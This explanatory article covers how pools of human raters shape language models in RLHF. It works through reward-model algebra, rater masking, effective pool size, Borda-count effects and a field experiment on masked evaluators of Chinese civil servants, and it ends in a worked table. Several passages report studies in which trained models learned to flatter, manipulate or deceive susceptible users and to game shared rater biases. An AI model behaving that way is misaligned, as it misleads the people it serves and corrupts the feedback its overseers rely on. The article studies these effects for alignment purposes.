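# Rotating rater pools: why hidden raters shift a model from pleasing individuals to exploiting biases they share

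## How raters' judgements train a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. How they answer comes largely from a later stage, in which people judge the model's answers and an algorithm makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The most common form of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone whose judgements are used in this process, and the rater pool is the group from which each answer's rater is drawn. Raters have tastes and blind spots, and training passes some of these on to the model. Which ones depends a good deal on whether the model's input contains any clue to who the rater is.

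Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into opening a bakery. One answer is four sentences long and points out that her plan leaves no money for the first six months of rent. Another is three times as long, puts its advice under headings, calls the plan exciting and mentions the rent near the end. A paid annotator draws this pair from a queue. He has never dealt with the model before, and nothing in its input describes him. If he picks the long answer, perhaps because it looks more thorough, training can teach the model only that answers like it do well on questions like hers.

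The judge could instead be the woman herself, after months of conversation with the same chatbot. Its stored notes record that she has already signed a lease and that she gets annoyed when people doubt her. She also gives the long answer a thumbs up. This time the model's input included facts about the judge, so training can tie the approval to those facts. The model can then learn to encourage people who have signed leases and dislike doubt, while staying blunt with everyone else.

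### The training loop

The training loop starts with a model that developers have already tuned on example answers. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, a rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over answers. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and the loop depends on that variation. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt and ask a rater which is best. Some developers ask for a score instead, say from 1 to 7. Scores are easy to aggregate, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters calibrate them differently, so one rater's 5 is another's 6.

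No workforce could judge every answer that training generates. Developers therefore fit a second network, the reward model, to the judgements they have, and it assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y given a prompt x. The usual bridge between these numbers and raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers y to y′:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

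The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula includes the prompt and the answers but not the rater. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumes all raters share one underlying preference mechanism, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Suppose 100 raters judge the bakery pair and 60 of them choose the long answer. The best-fitting gap is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60 raters firmly like such answers and 40 firmly dislike them, or all 100 are nearly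 indifferent and lean slightly towards the long answer, so the reward model keeps only the average preference.

In the last step the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores. Without a brake, this can push the policy towards strange text that happens to score well and that no rater ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

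average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance. Under this objective, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

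The trained policy's behaviour depends heavily on β. If the starting model gives the two bakery answers equal probability, and we ignore all other answers, then with β = 1 the trained policy produces the long answer 60% of the time, matching the split among the raters. With β = 0.1 it produces the long answer about 98% of the time, so its output barely reflects the 40 raters who preferred the short one. The penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of direction, so it restrains useful corrections as well as bad habits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about distortions in raters' judgement. Once the reward model has learned one, the policy optimises for it along with everything else.

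Developers vary this procedure. Direct Preference Optimization, which Coyne (2026) describes as increasingly popular in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Ordinary users often see only one answer and rate it with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so there is no comparison to train on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built their experiments around this case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In their setup, the developer collects conversations with the latest policy, trains on the rated ones using a method designed for unpaired data, and then repeats the process with the new policy. Comparison-based training is also rarely a single pass in production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and companies keep updating the preference data and reward models.

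### Who does the rating

The best-documented raters are paid. Coyne's review covers two contrasting arrangements from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic did not screen for agreement and mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

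The way researchers choose raters affects what the pool has in common. Testing raters for agreement with the researchers reduces rater-specific taste, the part of one rater's scoring that differs from the pool's average. It also makes the whole pool more likely to share the researchers' mistaken preferences. Such a preference is a shared bias, a tendency across most of the pool to score an answer above or below its quality.

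Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes partnerships with data work platforms, whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives one measure of how large this work is, but it doesn't show how many people took part or how a vendor decides who judges which answer. Outsiders can seldom work this out from the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that rater identifiers are not reliably available in RLHF datasets and that detailed logs of task routing are often missing. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain such design choices only partly or implicitly, or not at all.

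The make-up of the pool can matter as much as its size. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently and found that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results make it hard to assume that any reasonable sample of raters would show the same preferences, though they don't settle whether the full or the filtered pool was right.

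Users also rate models' answers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for Claude 4, which includes labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in to the use of their data for training, whether or not that data includes ratings. OpenAI said that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's model added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, the company also runs small trials with users to compare models on aggregate thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Visitors to public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena form another pool of raters. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and developers can train on the votes that the site's operators publish.

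A growing share of labels comes from other language models, which sometimes apply a written list of principles and sometimes extend a smaller set of human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified a set of "gold" comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models guided by the human preferences produced a larger number of "silver" labels. Labelling this way is cheap, but a model that labels a million comparisons is still one rater, so every quirk in its scoring is common to the whole pool.

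### Rotation, pooling and masking

Talk of "rotating" raters tends to run together three arrangements that can occur separately.

Rotation means changing who judges over time. A company might use one contractor team in March and another in April. If it trains on each team's labels as they arrive, the policy drifts towards the March team's taste and then towards the April team's. This happens even if the policy has no information about which team is judging, because the same team's taste shapes the reward throughout the month.

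Pooling combines many raters' judgements into one body of training data, usually through a single reward model. This produces the average in the 60–40 example. Pooling the labels does not determine what the policy's input contains when it writes. Williams and colleagues trained on feedback from a whole population of simulated users, but each conversation included the user's background. Their model learned to treat susceptible users differently even when they made up only 2% of the population.

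Masking means hiding the rater's identity from whoever does the work until the work is done. For a language model, the policy's input must contain no cues, where a cue is any information about who will rate the answer. A name would be a cue, and so would a line in the prompt that reveals the rater's politics. A company can mask its raters and still record which annotator produced which label, as long as it keeps that record out of the policy's input.

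Masking, which hides the rater's identity from the model, does little when there is only one rater. If the same hidden person rates every answer and dislikes semicolons, the model will stop using semicolons for everyone. When there are several possible raters with different tastes, masking can prevent targeting, which means giving different raters different answers because of what wins each one's approval. Targeting requires a cue about who the rater is, and this condition can be stated exactly in terms of the average reward given the input. The most relevant arrangement for training is therefore a varied pool with masking, and rotation helps mainly by adding variety to the pool.

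### Influence activities

When people's prospects depend on an evaluator's opinion, they may put effort into improving that opinion instead of into the organisation's goals. Economists call this an influence activity. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that because contracts rarely compensate workers for managers' later decisions, workers who cannot easily change jobs will waste valuable time trying to sway those decisions. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, added that the people who have the information an organisation needs often have a personal stake in its decisions, which gives them a reason to shape what they report. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) give the example of candidates for promotion who polish their credentials at the expense of their current work.

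Milgrom and Roberts argue that a boss cannot credibly promise to ignore these attempts at influence. A firm might like to announce that it will promote whoever is most productive, but candidates can foresee that it will later want whoever looks best qualified for the new post. The 1988 paper considers three remedies: limiting access to decision makers and participation in decisions, changing the criteria for decisions, and paying people directly to spend their time well. An efficient organisation uses the payments last. Masking is a way of limiting access, and it works without evaluators having to keep a promise to be unmoved. Like other limits on access, it leaves useful information unused because people cannot communicate.

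Some influence activity is real work. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested masking on Chinese civil servants who each had two supervisors. It takes from Milgrom and Roberts a distinction between productive influence, such as extra effort on tasks that the evaluator can see, and nonproductive influence, such as "buttering up" the evaluator with personal favours. The study itself focuses on a different distinction, between effort aimed at one evaluator and effort on tasks that both supervisors value.

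That second line is more useful for language models, but it needs care. Telling the bakery owner that she was right to sign her lease may win her approval but would mean nothing to the annotator. Checking the arithmetic in her plan would help her and should please them both. Headings and a confident tone may also please them both, even if the advice is poor. In a township office, work that both supervisors value is a reasonable stand-in for good work. But most of a pool of chatbot raters can like the same wrong thing, so their shared approval doesn't guarantee that an answer is good.

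The employees in these theories are rational and self-interested, but the comparison holds even if a language model is neither, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. Suppose two in every hundred sampled answers happen to open with a compliment. If raters score those answers slightly higher, the update makes compliments slightly more common, and the next round contains more of them to reward. The model doesn't have to represent a rater or plan to please one. The same is true when it learns to tailor answers to particular raters using a cue in the input.

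The experiments of Williams and colleagues are consistent with this account. They started from a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some bad advice in one of the four settings. Their algorithm explored only by random sampling, and the simulated users approved of harmful answers. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. When the researchers gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad, they found some reasoning consistent with strategic manipulation of users, but they were far more struck by how heavily the reasoning leaned towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded. The models had learned the behaviour without any such written reasoning during training.

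## Why a hidden rater cannot be targeted

A policy learns to do what scores well on average across the raters it might face. That average reflects the tastes most raters share, and one rater's personal taste barely affects it.

### Splitting a rater's score

Write the score that rater i gives to answer y on prompt x as a sum of three terms:

sᵢ(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + dᵢ(x, y)

The first term, q, is the quality of the answer. The shared bias, b, is the pool's average score minus q. The rater-specific taste, dᵢ, is the remainder of rater i's score. Because b accounts for all of the average error, the dᵢ average to zero over the pool for every answer. People will disagree about what counts as quality, but the algebra is the same under any definition.

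Suppose the developer assigns raters at random and the policy's input contains no cue. The policy then has to produce the same distribution of answers whoever is going to judge, so it cannot tailor anything. It can still adopt a habit with everyone, and the expected reward for an answer is

E[sᵢ(x, y)] = q(x, y) + b(x, y)

because the dᵢ cancel. Training therefore maximises quality plus shared bias.

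Suppose a pool has 50 raters, each equally likely to judge any answer. One rater loves to hear that her instincts are good, and she gives an answer 1 more point if it praises them. The other 49 find this praise slightly irritating and take off 0.1. On average, the praise changes the score by (1 − 4.9)/50 = −0.078, so training makes it rarer. Extra length gains 0.2 points with 40 raters and loses 0.1 with the other 10, for a mean change of +0.14. Training therefore makes answers longer, even though no rater rewards length more than a fifth as much as the one rater rewards praise.

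If neither feature affects quality, b is −0.078 for praise and +0.14 for length. The praise-loving rater's dᵢ for praise is +1.078, but the policy cannot exploit it.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this result for Direct Preference Optimization. They give each annotator a personal bias towards some feature of an answer and split those biases into a shared mean and individual deviations. A policy that isn't told who voted can represent the mean but not the deviations, unless they are all zero. They also prove that quality (q) cannot be separated from bias (b) using votes alone. If every annotator favours long answers by the same amount, the votes look exactly as they would if long answers really were better by that amount.

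Their experiments fit the proof. They simulated 60 annotators with known biases towards answers signed with certain first names, then trained policies with a correction for those biases. One version of the correction used a single number per feature for the whole pool, and another added a deviation for each annotator. The second version recovered the individual biases well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 on the two features, but this had almost no effect on the policy, which matched the first version's to within about 0.01. The simulated votes followed the same additive model as the proof, so the experiments mostly confirm that the optimisation behaves as the algebra predicts, and real tastes may fit that model less well.

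### What a cue is worth

If the input does contain a cue, the policy can choose its answer after seeing it. Decision theorists call the resulting improvement the value of information. For a cue c, and leaving the prompt out of the notation, it is

gain = average over c of [max over y of E(s | c, y)] − max over y of E(s | y)

The gain is never negative, because a policy can always ignore the cue. It is zero if the same answer is best for every cue. Targeting therefore needs raters who reward different answers and a cue that carries information about which rater the policy faces. A rater who marks every answer a point lower than his colleagues doesn't meet the first condition, because knowing that he is the judge changes the expected score but not the choice of answer.

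With a perfect cue in the 50-rater example, the policy praises the reader's instincts only when the susceptible rater is judging. It gains 1 point in one conversation out of 50, or 0.02 on average. That looks negligible on a dashboard of average ratings, but in her conversations the praise raises the rating by the full point, and the update for those inputs reflects this. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to single out susceptible users who made up the same share, 2%.

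The cue doesn't have to be perfect. If p is the chance that the susceptible rater is judging, praise pays when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.1 > 0

which holds when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Without a cue, the odds of facing her are 1 to 49, and the policy needs odds better than 1 to 10. The cue must therefore be more than 4.9 times as likely to appear when she is judging as when someone else is. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

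Suppose that each prompt carries a time stamp and that the rater who rewards praise works the night shift. With nine colleagues on that shift, she judges one night-time answer in 10, and praise at night earns a mean of +0.01. With 19 colleagues, it loses a mean of 0.045, so the time stamp alone is not enough to target her. But cues that are each too weak alone can work together. If half of those 20 night workers, including her, handle questions about money, a money question at night narrows the field to 10 people, and praise again earns a mean of +0.01.

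A prompt can reveal who is likely to be rating it even if it contains no personal information. Companies have good reasons to send medical questions to nurses and French questions to French speakers, but doing so makes the question a clue to the rater's identity. For masking to work, a developer has to consider how many people could plausibly be rating a given prompt, which may be far fewer than the total number of raters.

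Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction between annotators and users. They argue that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only the kinds of gaming that work on average across all annotators. They make an exception for annotators who chat with the model before rating it, since the conversation reveals something about them. They make this argument in their discussion but did not test it.

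### Where the cancellation is incomplete

The result in the example depends on the −0.1 from the other 49 raters. If they scored the praise at 0 instead, its mean would be 1/50, or +0.02, and training would select it, though weakly. Under the drift penalty described earlier, the odds of an answer with the praise against the same answer without it are multiplied by e^(gain/β). With β = 0.1, a gain of 0.02 multiplies the odds by about 1.2. If the policy could identify the susceptible rater, the gain would be her full point, which would multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

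Suppose the starting model praises the reader's instincts in 2% of its answers. If the rater is hidden, weak selection raises that to about 2.4%. If she is identified, the model praises her in 99.8% of the answers she judges. If she is hidden and the other 49 raters each take off 0.1 for the praise, the rate falls to just under 1%.

Weak selection can still matter, because with a much looser penalty of β = 0.01, the factor of 1.2 becomes 7.4. Small tactics can also add up. If each of the 50 raters had a different favourite touch that nobody else minded, and one answer could include them all, that answer would gain a full point with every rater. In practice, the touches compete for space and for raters' patience, so most of them have some downside. This is still a reason to expect hidden raters to produce answers with a bit of everything in them.

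The cancellation also holds only for averages over many ratings. If answers with the praise receive 10 ratings, there is an 18% chance that at least one comes from the susceptible rater, and a single rating from her would make the average positive. With 100 ratings, she would have to supply at least 10, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000. Rare behaviours receive few ratings, so early in training a tactic can score well by chance even though more data would have ruled it out.

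Voluntary feedback breaks the result in a different way. The algebra assumes that the answer has no influence on who rates it, but with a thumbs-up button, the answer can affect who clicks. If the 49 mildly irritated people leave without clicking and the delighted one clicks thumbs up, all the recorded ratings of the praise are positive, so the policy learns to praise everybody. The policy uses no cue and isn't targeting anyone, but everyone gets the praise that one person liked because only she voted.

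### When one rater supplies most of the labels

When one hidden rater supplies every label, as in the semicolon example, no other rater's taste can offset theirs. Real pools fall somewhere between this case and 50 raters who each supply an equal share of the labels, so the number of raters can be a misleading guide to how much individual tastes cancel out.

A better measure is the effective pool size, which weights raters by their share of the labels. If rater i supplies a share wᵢ,

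effective pool = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … )

Fifty equal raters give an effective pool of 50. If one rater instead supplies 40% of the labels and 60 others supply 1% each, the headcount rises to 61, but the effective pool falls to 1/(0.16 + 0.006), or about 6. If the 40% rater is the one who loves praise, the mean for praise is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.34. That is well over twice the mean for length in the original pool, even though the policy has no information about who she is.

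The break-even point is still 1 in 11, because a rater's share of the labels is also the chance that she is judging. Her share is therefore the number to check for any particular tactic, while the effective pool size summarises the risk across all raters.

Crowd work tends to concentrate in a few hands. The early evidence is about people who wrote test questions rather than rated answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets used to train and test language models. One of the 84 people who wrote OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, produced 24% of it. In CommonsenseQA, which had 132 writers, the top five each produced between 10.8% and 17.1%. Those shares imply an effective pool of at most 10. If those five had been raters, each would have been above the 1 in 11 line.

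The models in that study learned the prolific writers' habits. BERT, a small language model of the time, could recognise CommonsenseQA's top five writers from their questions alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the writer's identifier to the input raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%, so knowing the writer helped even with science questions. On groups of OpenBookQA writers absent from the training data, accuracy fell by up to 23 points compared with a random split. The third dataset, MNLI, was much larger and more evenly spread across writers, who were harder to recognise. Geva and colleagues suggest that size and a more even distribution may make a model less sensitive to individual writers.

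For preference data, the clearest public case is Anthropic's work with crowdworkers, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Even if they split that share evenly, the effective pool was no larger than 31, however many others contributed the rest. Anthropic then reviewed these workers' conversations and kept working with the ones who wrote well, which is a sensible way to get good data but also gives a few people lasting influence. At an even 4% each, none of them would have had a large enough share to make the praise tactic worthwhile. With an uneven split, one or two might have, but the individual shares aren't public.

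Later datasets vary a great deal:

| Dataset | People | Typical contribution | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hotter and Colder* (2025), labels on Icelandic blog comments | 170 | median 27.5 labels, mean 113.7 | a small group did much of the work |
| *3D Arena* (2025), public votes on generated 3D objects | 8,096 | median 8 votes, mean 15.2 | 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes each |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), preferences between chatbot answers | 3,603 | median 26 conversations, maximum 249 | nobody supplied much more than 0.5% of the conversations |

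The last of these shows that a developer can avoid the problem by paying for a broad pool of raters. No rater's share is much above 0.5%, so the effective pool is at least 195 raters before topic or language narrows it. *3D Arena* treats its vote distribution as evidence of broad engagement, with no dominance by a few "super voters". That is probably fair for individual voters, but based on the published figures, the most active 3.7% could together have cast anywhere from an eighth to two-thirds of the votes.

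*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the vote data from Arena, the best-known public pool of chatbot ratings, omit voters' identities and that one person may have voted many times. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many votes each person cast, and developers who train on the data don't know whether they are fitting the preferences of many people or of a few enthusiasts.

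### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

The algebra so far averages scores, but most preference data are comparisons, which record which answer won but not by how much. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the company dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns from data like these. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or purpose in judging. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives when a random rater compares them. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn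 uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit anything, so the result holds only approximately for real systems.

The 50-rater example clearly shows the difference from a mean score when raters always pick the answer they score higher. Each row compares an answer with the feature to the same answer without it.

| Feature | Effect on raters' scores | Mean effect | Share who prefer it |
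|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +1 with one, −0.1 with 49 | −0.078 | 2% |
| Praise, with a fanatical admirer | +10 with one, −0.1 with 49 | +0.102 | 2% |
| Extra length | +0.2 with 40, −0.1 with 10 | +0.14 | 80% |
| Extra length that badly hinders a few | +0.2 with 40, −1 with 10 | −0.04 | 80% |

Training on mean scores would teach the model to praise if the one rater who likes praise liked it enough. Training on comparisons would not, because she has one vote however strongly she feels. Comparisons therefore protect better than scores against a rare and intense taste, but they also don't count how strongly a minority dislikes something, as the last row shows. Each of ten raters loses five times as much from extra length as each of the others gains, so extra length lowers the average score. It still wins four comparisons in five, so the model learns it.

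Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need it, but a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons learns to leave it out.

Another of their results is that an answer's Borda count equals the average, over raters, of its percentile rank among all the answers as each rater scores them. A percentile can't go above 100, so in a pool of 50 equally weighted raters, no rater can move an answer's Borda count by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap also means that the dᵢ no longer cancel exactly. The remainder depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it is the same for every rater. It changes which habit the policy adopts with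 everyone, but it doesn't let the policy treat one hidden rater differently from another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that mean score and Borda count rank answers identically when raters' deviations from the mean behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. This assumption is plausible for fatigue or carelessness, but it poorly describes reactions to a feature that one person adores and 49 dislike. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the mean ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

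Real raters are less decisive than those in the table, which softens the contrast. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a separate Bradley–Terry model, so a user with a slight preference chooses almost at random and one with a strong preference chooses almost consistently. If the example's scores are read as log-odds, praise wins 48.0% of comparisons and length wins 53.5%. These rates convert back to score gaps of −0.080 and +0.140, almost exactly the means. So when the differences are small, noisy choices preserve a good deal of information about the strength of preferences.

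Pooled votes only partly reflect how strongly each rater feels. A rater who likes praise by 1 point picks it 73% of the time, and a rater who likes it by 10 points picks it almost always, so a preference ten times as strong adds only about a third more votes. A single rater with an extreme preference is therefore still outvoted. The simulated data of Ferrara and colleagues contain a milder case, in which two groups of annotators favoured one kind of name and a third group leaned the other way. The average bias was 1.13 in log-odds, but the estimate from the pooled votes was only 0.70.

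Gölz and colleagues point out that repeated comparisons from the same known person would reveal how strong her preferences are. Without labels on the raters, and with perhaps one comparison from each, a developer cannot sort them into groups. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by how far the average user's satisfaction can fall below the best achievable. The loss grows as raters become more decisive. When they are very decisive, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the unavoidable minimum, and a limit on drift from the starting model can make it far worse. These bounds are for populations chosen to be difficult, and they don't measure how much a typical chatbot's users lose.

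With more than two answers, the ranking also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose 26 of the 50 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 24 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 26 to 24, so it wins 52% of its comparisons on average. B wins 74%, because everyone prefers it to C, so the reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. If C had been left out, A would have come first. A developer who adds a batch of poor answers to the comparisons can therefore change the order of the good ones, even if no rater changes her mind.

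Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. The 26 who want A could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would drop to 48% and A would win. Raters would have to coordinate to do this. Random assignment makes that harder, but prolific raters in a small pool have more room to try.

Trained reward models also depart from the Bradley–Terry formula in a way that favours narrow majorities. Under the formula, a pair of responses that splits the raters should get a small score gap and a unanimous pair a large one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models gave similar gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs with high agreement, even when the training data included every annotator's label. If this holds widely, a feature that 60% of raters like could get nearly as much reward as one that they all like, and training would push the policy toward it almost as strongly.

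One response is to train the reward model to show where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of likely scores for each answer. They tested them on Anthropic's data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the reward model's input didn't show which standard a rater had used. A standard reward model trained on this mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The method relies on raters disagreeing, so when nearly all of them like the same wrong thing, the range is narrow and doesn't reveal the error.

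## Field evidence from workers who did not know their evaluator

De Janvry and colleagues tested masking in a real workplace, among Chinese civil servants. They worked with two provincial governments that employed 3,785 recent graduates as clerks, teachers and nurses in 788 rural townships. The graduates had two-year contracts, and nearly all wanted the permanent post that could follow. Their work is hard to measure, so the decision about who gets one rests largely on a supervisor's opinion.

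Chinese public bodies have two leaders of the same rank, one from the party and one from the administration. Both give the graduate tasks, but only one evaluates her each year. In the experiment, the researchers drew the evaluator at random. In September 2017, two-thirds of the graduates received a letter naming their evaluator (the revealed group). The other third received a letter saying that the researchers would pick one of their two supervisors at the end of the cycle (the masked group). The researchers never told the supervisors which of them was the evaluator. In June 2018, they collected ratings on a 1-to-7 scale from both supervisors and up to five colleagues.

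The evaluator's opinion mattered for the graduate's career. Each extra point from him was associated with a 7.3 percentage point higher chance of a permanent post (standard error 1.1). An extra point from the other supervisor was associated with a 1.5 percentage point higher chance (standard error 1.1), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### What masking changed

To measure the evaluator's advantage, the researchers randomly labelled each graduate's supervisors 1 and 2 and subtracted supervisor 2's score from supervisor 1's. In the revealed group, this difference was 0.311 points higher when supervisor 1 was the evaluator than when supervisor 2 was (standard error 0.082). In the masked group, the estimate was −0.097 (standard error 0.121), so the researchers detected no advantage.

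That comparison counts the advantage twice, because moving the evaluator's role from supervisor 2 to supervisor 1 raises one side of the subtraction and lowers the other. The average gap between a known evaluator and the other supervisor is therefore about half of 0.311, or 0.16 points. An earlier summary, *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2022), gave raw gaps of 0.22 points in the revealed group and 0.02 in the masked group. Colleagues partly noticed the difference. When the researchers asked them to guess which supervisor would be more positive, those in the revealed group picked the evaluator 57% of the time, although nobody had told them who he was.

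Masking also changed how well the graduates did on other measures:

| Outcome | Effect of masking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.217 | 0.035 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.215 | 0.059 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.049 | 0.055 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates (yuan) | +48.81 | 22.41 |
| Monthly pay, nurses only (yuan) | +115.54 | 61.94 |
| Chance of a permanent post (percentage points) | +1.4 | 2.4 |

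The rise in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues rated generously, with an average of 71% putting the graduate in the top 10% of the office, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's level. The pay gain is 2.3%. Basic pay is the same for graduates of the same type and year in the same county, so the difference comes from bonuses. For nurses, the gain equals nearly six extra night shifts a month, but the estimate is based on only 193 people.

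In the revealed group, an evaluator from the graduate's home county rated her 0.189 points higher (0.067) than an evaluator from elsewhere did. In the masked group the estimate was −0.067 (0.088). The supervisor knew where she came from in both groups, so if he had preferred people from his own county, he should have rated her higher in the masked group too. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that the graduates' own behavior produced the difference, probably because a supervisor from home is easier to court.

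The experiment lost 24.5% of its participants before the final survey. Most dropped out because they or their supervisors changed posts, and others left for graduate school or a different job. Masking had no detectable effect on the dropout rate, but it could still have distorted the results by changing who dropped out. In their online appendix, de Janvry and colleagues therefore calculate how much this could change the estimates. The gain in colleagues' ratings stays between 0.180 and 0.238. The gain in pay ranges from about 5 yuan (standard error 100) to 53 yuan (standard error 30), so the pay result is much less secure.

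The graduates' behaviour seems to have produced the gap, rather than kinder scoring by evaluators who knew their role. About two-thirds of the supervisors in the revealed group learned of their role only after they had given their scores, and the estimated advantage was similar among the unaware (0.326) and the aware (0.352).

### The model, and an activity it leaves out

De Janvry and colleagues explain these results with a model of how a worker divides her time. She can spend it on common work X, which both supervisors see and value, on work xⱼ that only supervisor j assigns or sees, or on flattering supervisor j, written uⱼ. Supervisor j's score is

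Yⱼ = αX + xⱼ + uⱼ

where α is the weight he gives to common work. The organisation benefits only from X + x₁ + x₂. If sⱼ is the chance that supervisor j's score decides her future, she chooses her hours to maximise

αX + s₁(x₁ + u₁) + s₂(x₂ + u₂) − costs of effort

with all the hours adding up to a fixed total T. The cost of each kind of activity rises more and more steeply as she does more of it.

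When the worker knows that supervisor 1 is the evaluator, s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 0. An extra hour spent on his pet project, or on making him tea, raises her evaluation score by 1. When the evaluator is hidden, s₁ and s₂ are both ½, so the same hour raises her score by ½ on average. An extra hour of common work raises it by α in both cases, because common work counts whichever supervisor is chosen. Masking halves the return on xⱼ and uⱼ but doesn't change the return on X, so she moves time into X.

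The model also explains the pattern in the supervisors' ratings. The non-evaluator gains from masking because he gets more common work and perhaps some personal attention. The evaluator gets more common work but loses personal attention, so the score he gives can rise or fall. In the model, every hour not spent on flattery is productive, so less flattery always means more productive work.

That last step holds only because the model contains no way to waste time that pleases both supervisors. The following extension adds one and is not part of the paper by de Janvry and colleagues. Let U be the hours spent on an unproductive activity that both supervisors like, such as padding reports or sitting at a desk until both of them have gone home. Each supervisor gives it a weight of γ:

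Yⱼ = αX + γU + xⱼ + uⱼ

The expected return on an hour of U is s₁γ + s₂γ, which equals γ because s₁ and s₂ add up to 1. This holds whether or not the worker knows her evaluator. Masking makes personal attention less rewarding, so she spends less time on it and shifts part of the time saved to U. Productive work is now T − (u₁ + u₂) − U, so masking increases it only if u₁ + u₂ falls by more than U rises.

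Suppose she works a 40-hour week, α is 2, γ is 1.2, and spending h hours on any one of the four activities costs her 0.05h². Her best choices are then:

| Hours a week | Evaluator revealed | Evaluator masked |
|---|---|---|
| Common work (X) | 17 | 19.5 |
| Unproductive activity that both like (U) | 9 | 11.5 |
| Work for one supervisor (x₁ + x₂) | 7 | 4.5 |
| Flattery (u₁ + u₂) | 7 | 4.5 |
| **Productive total** | **24** | **24** |

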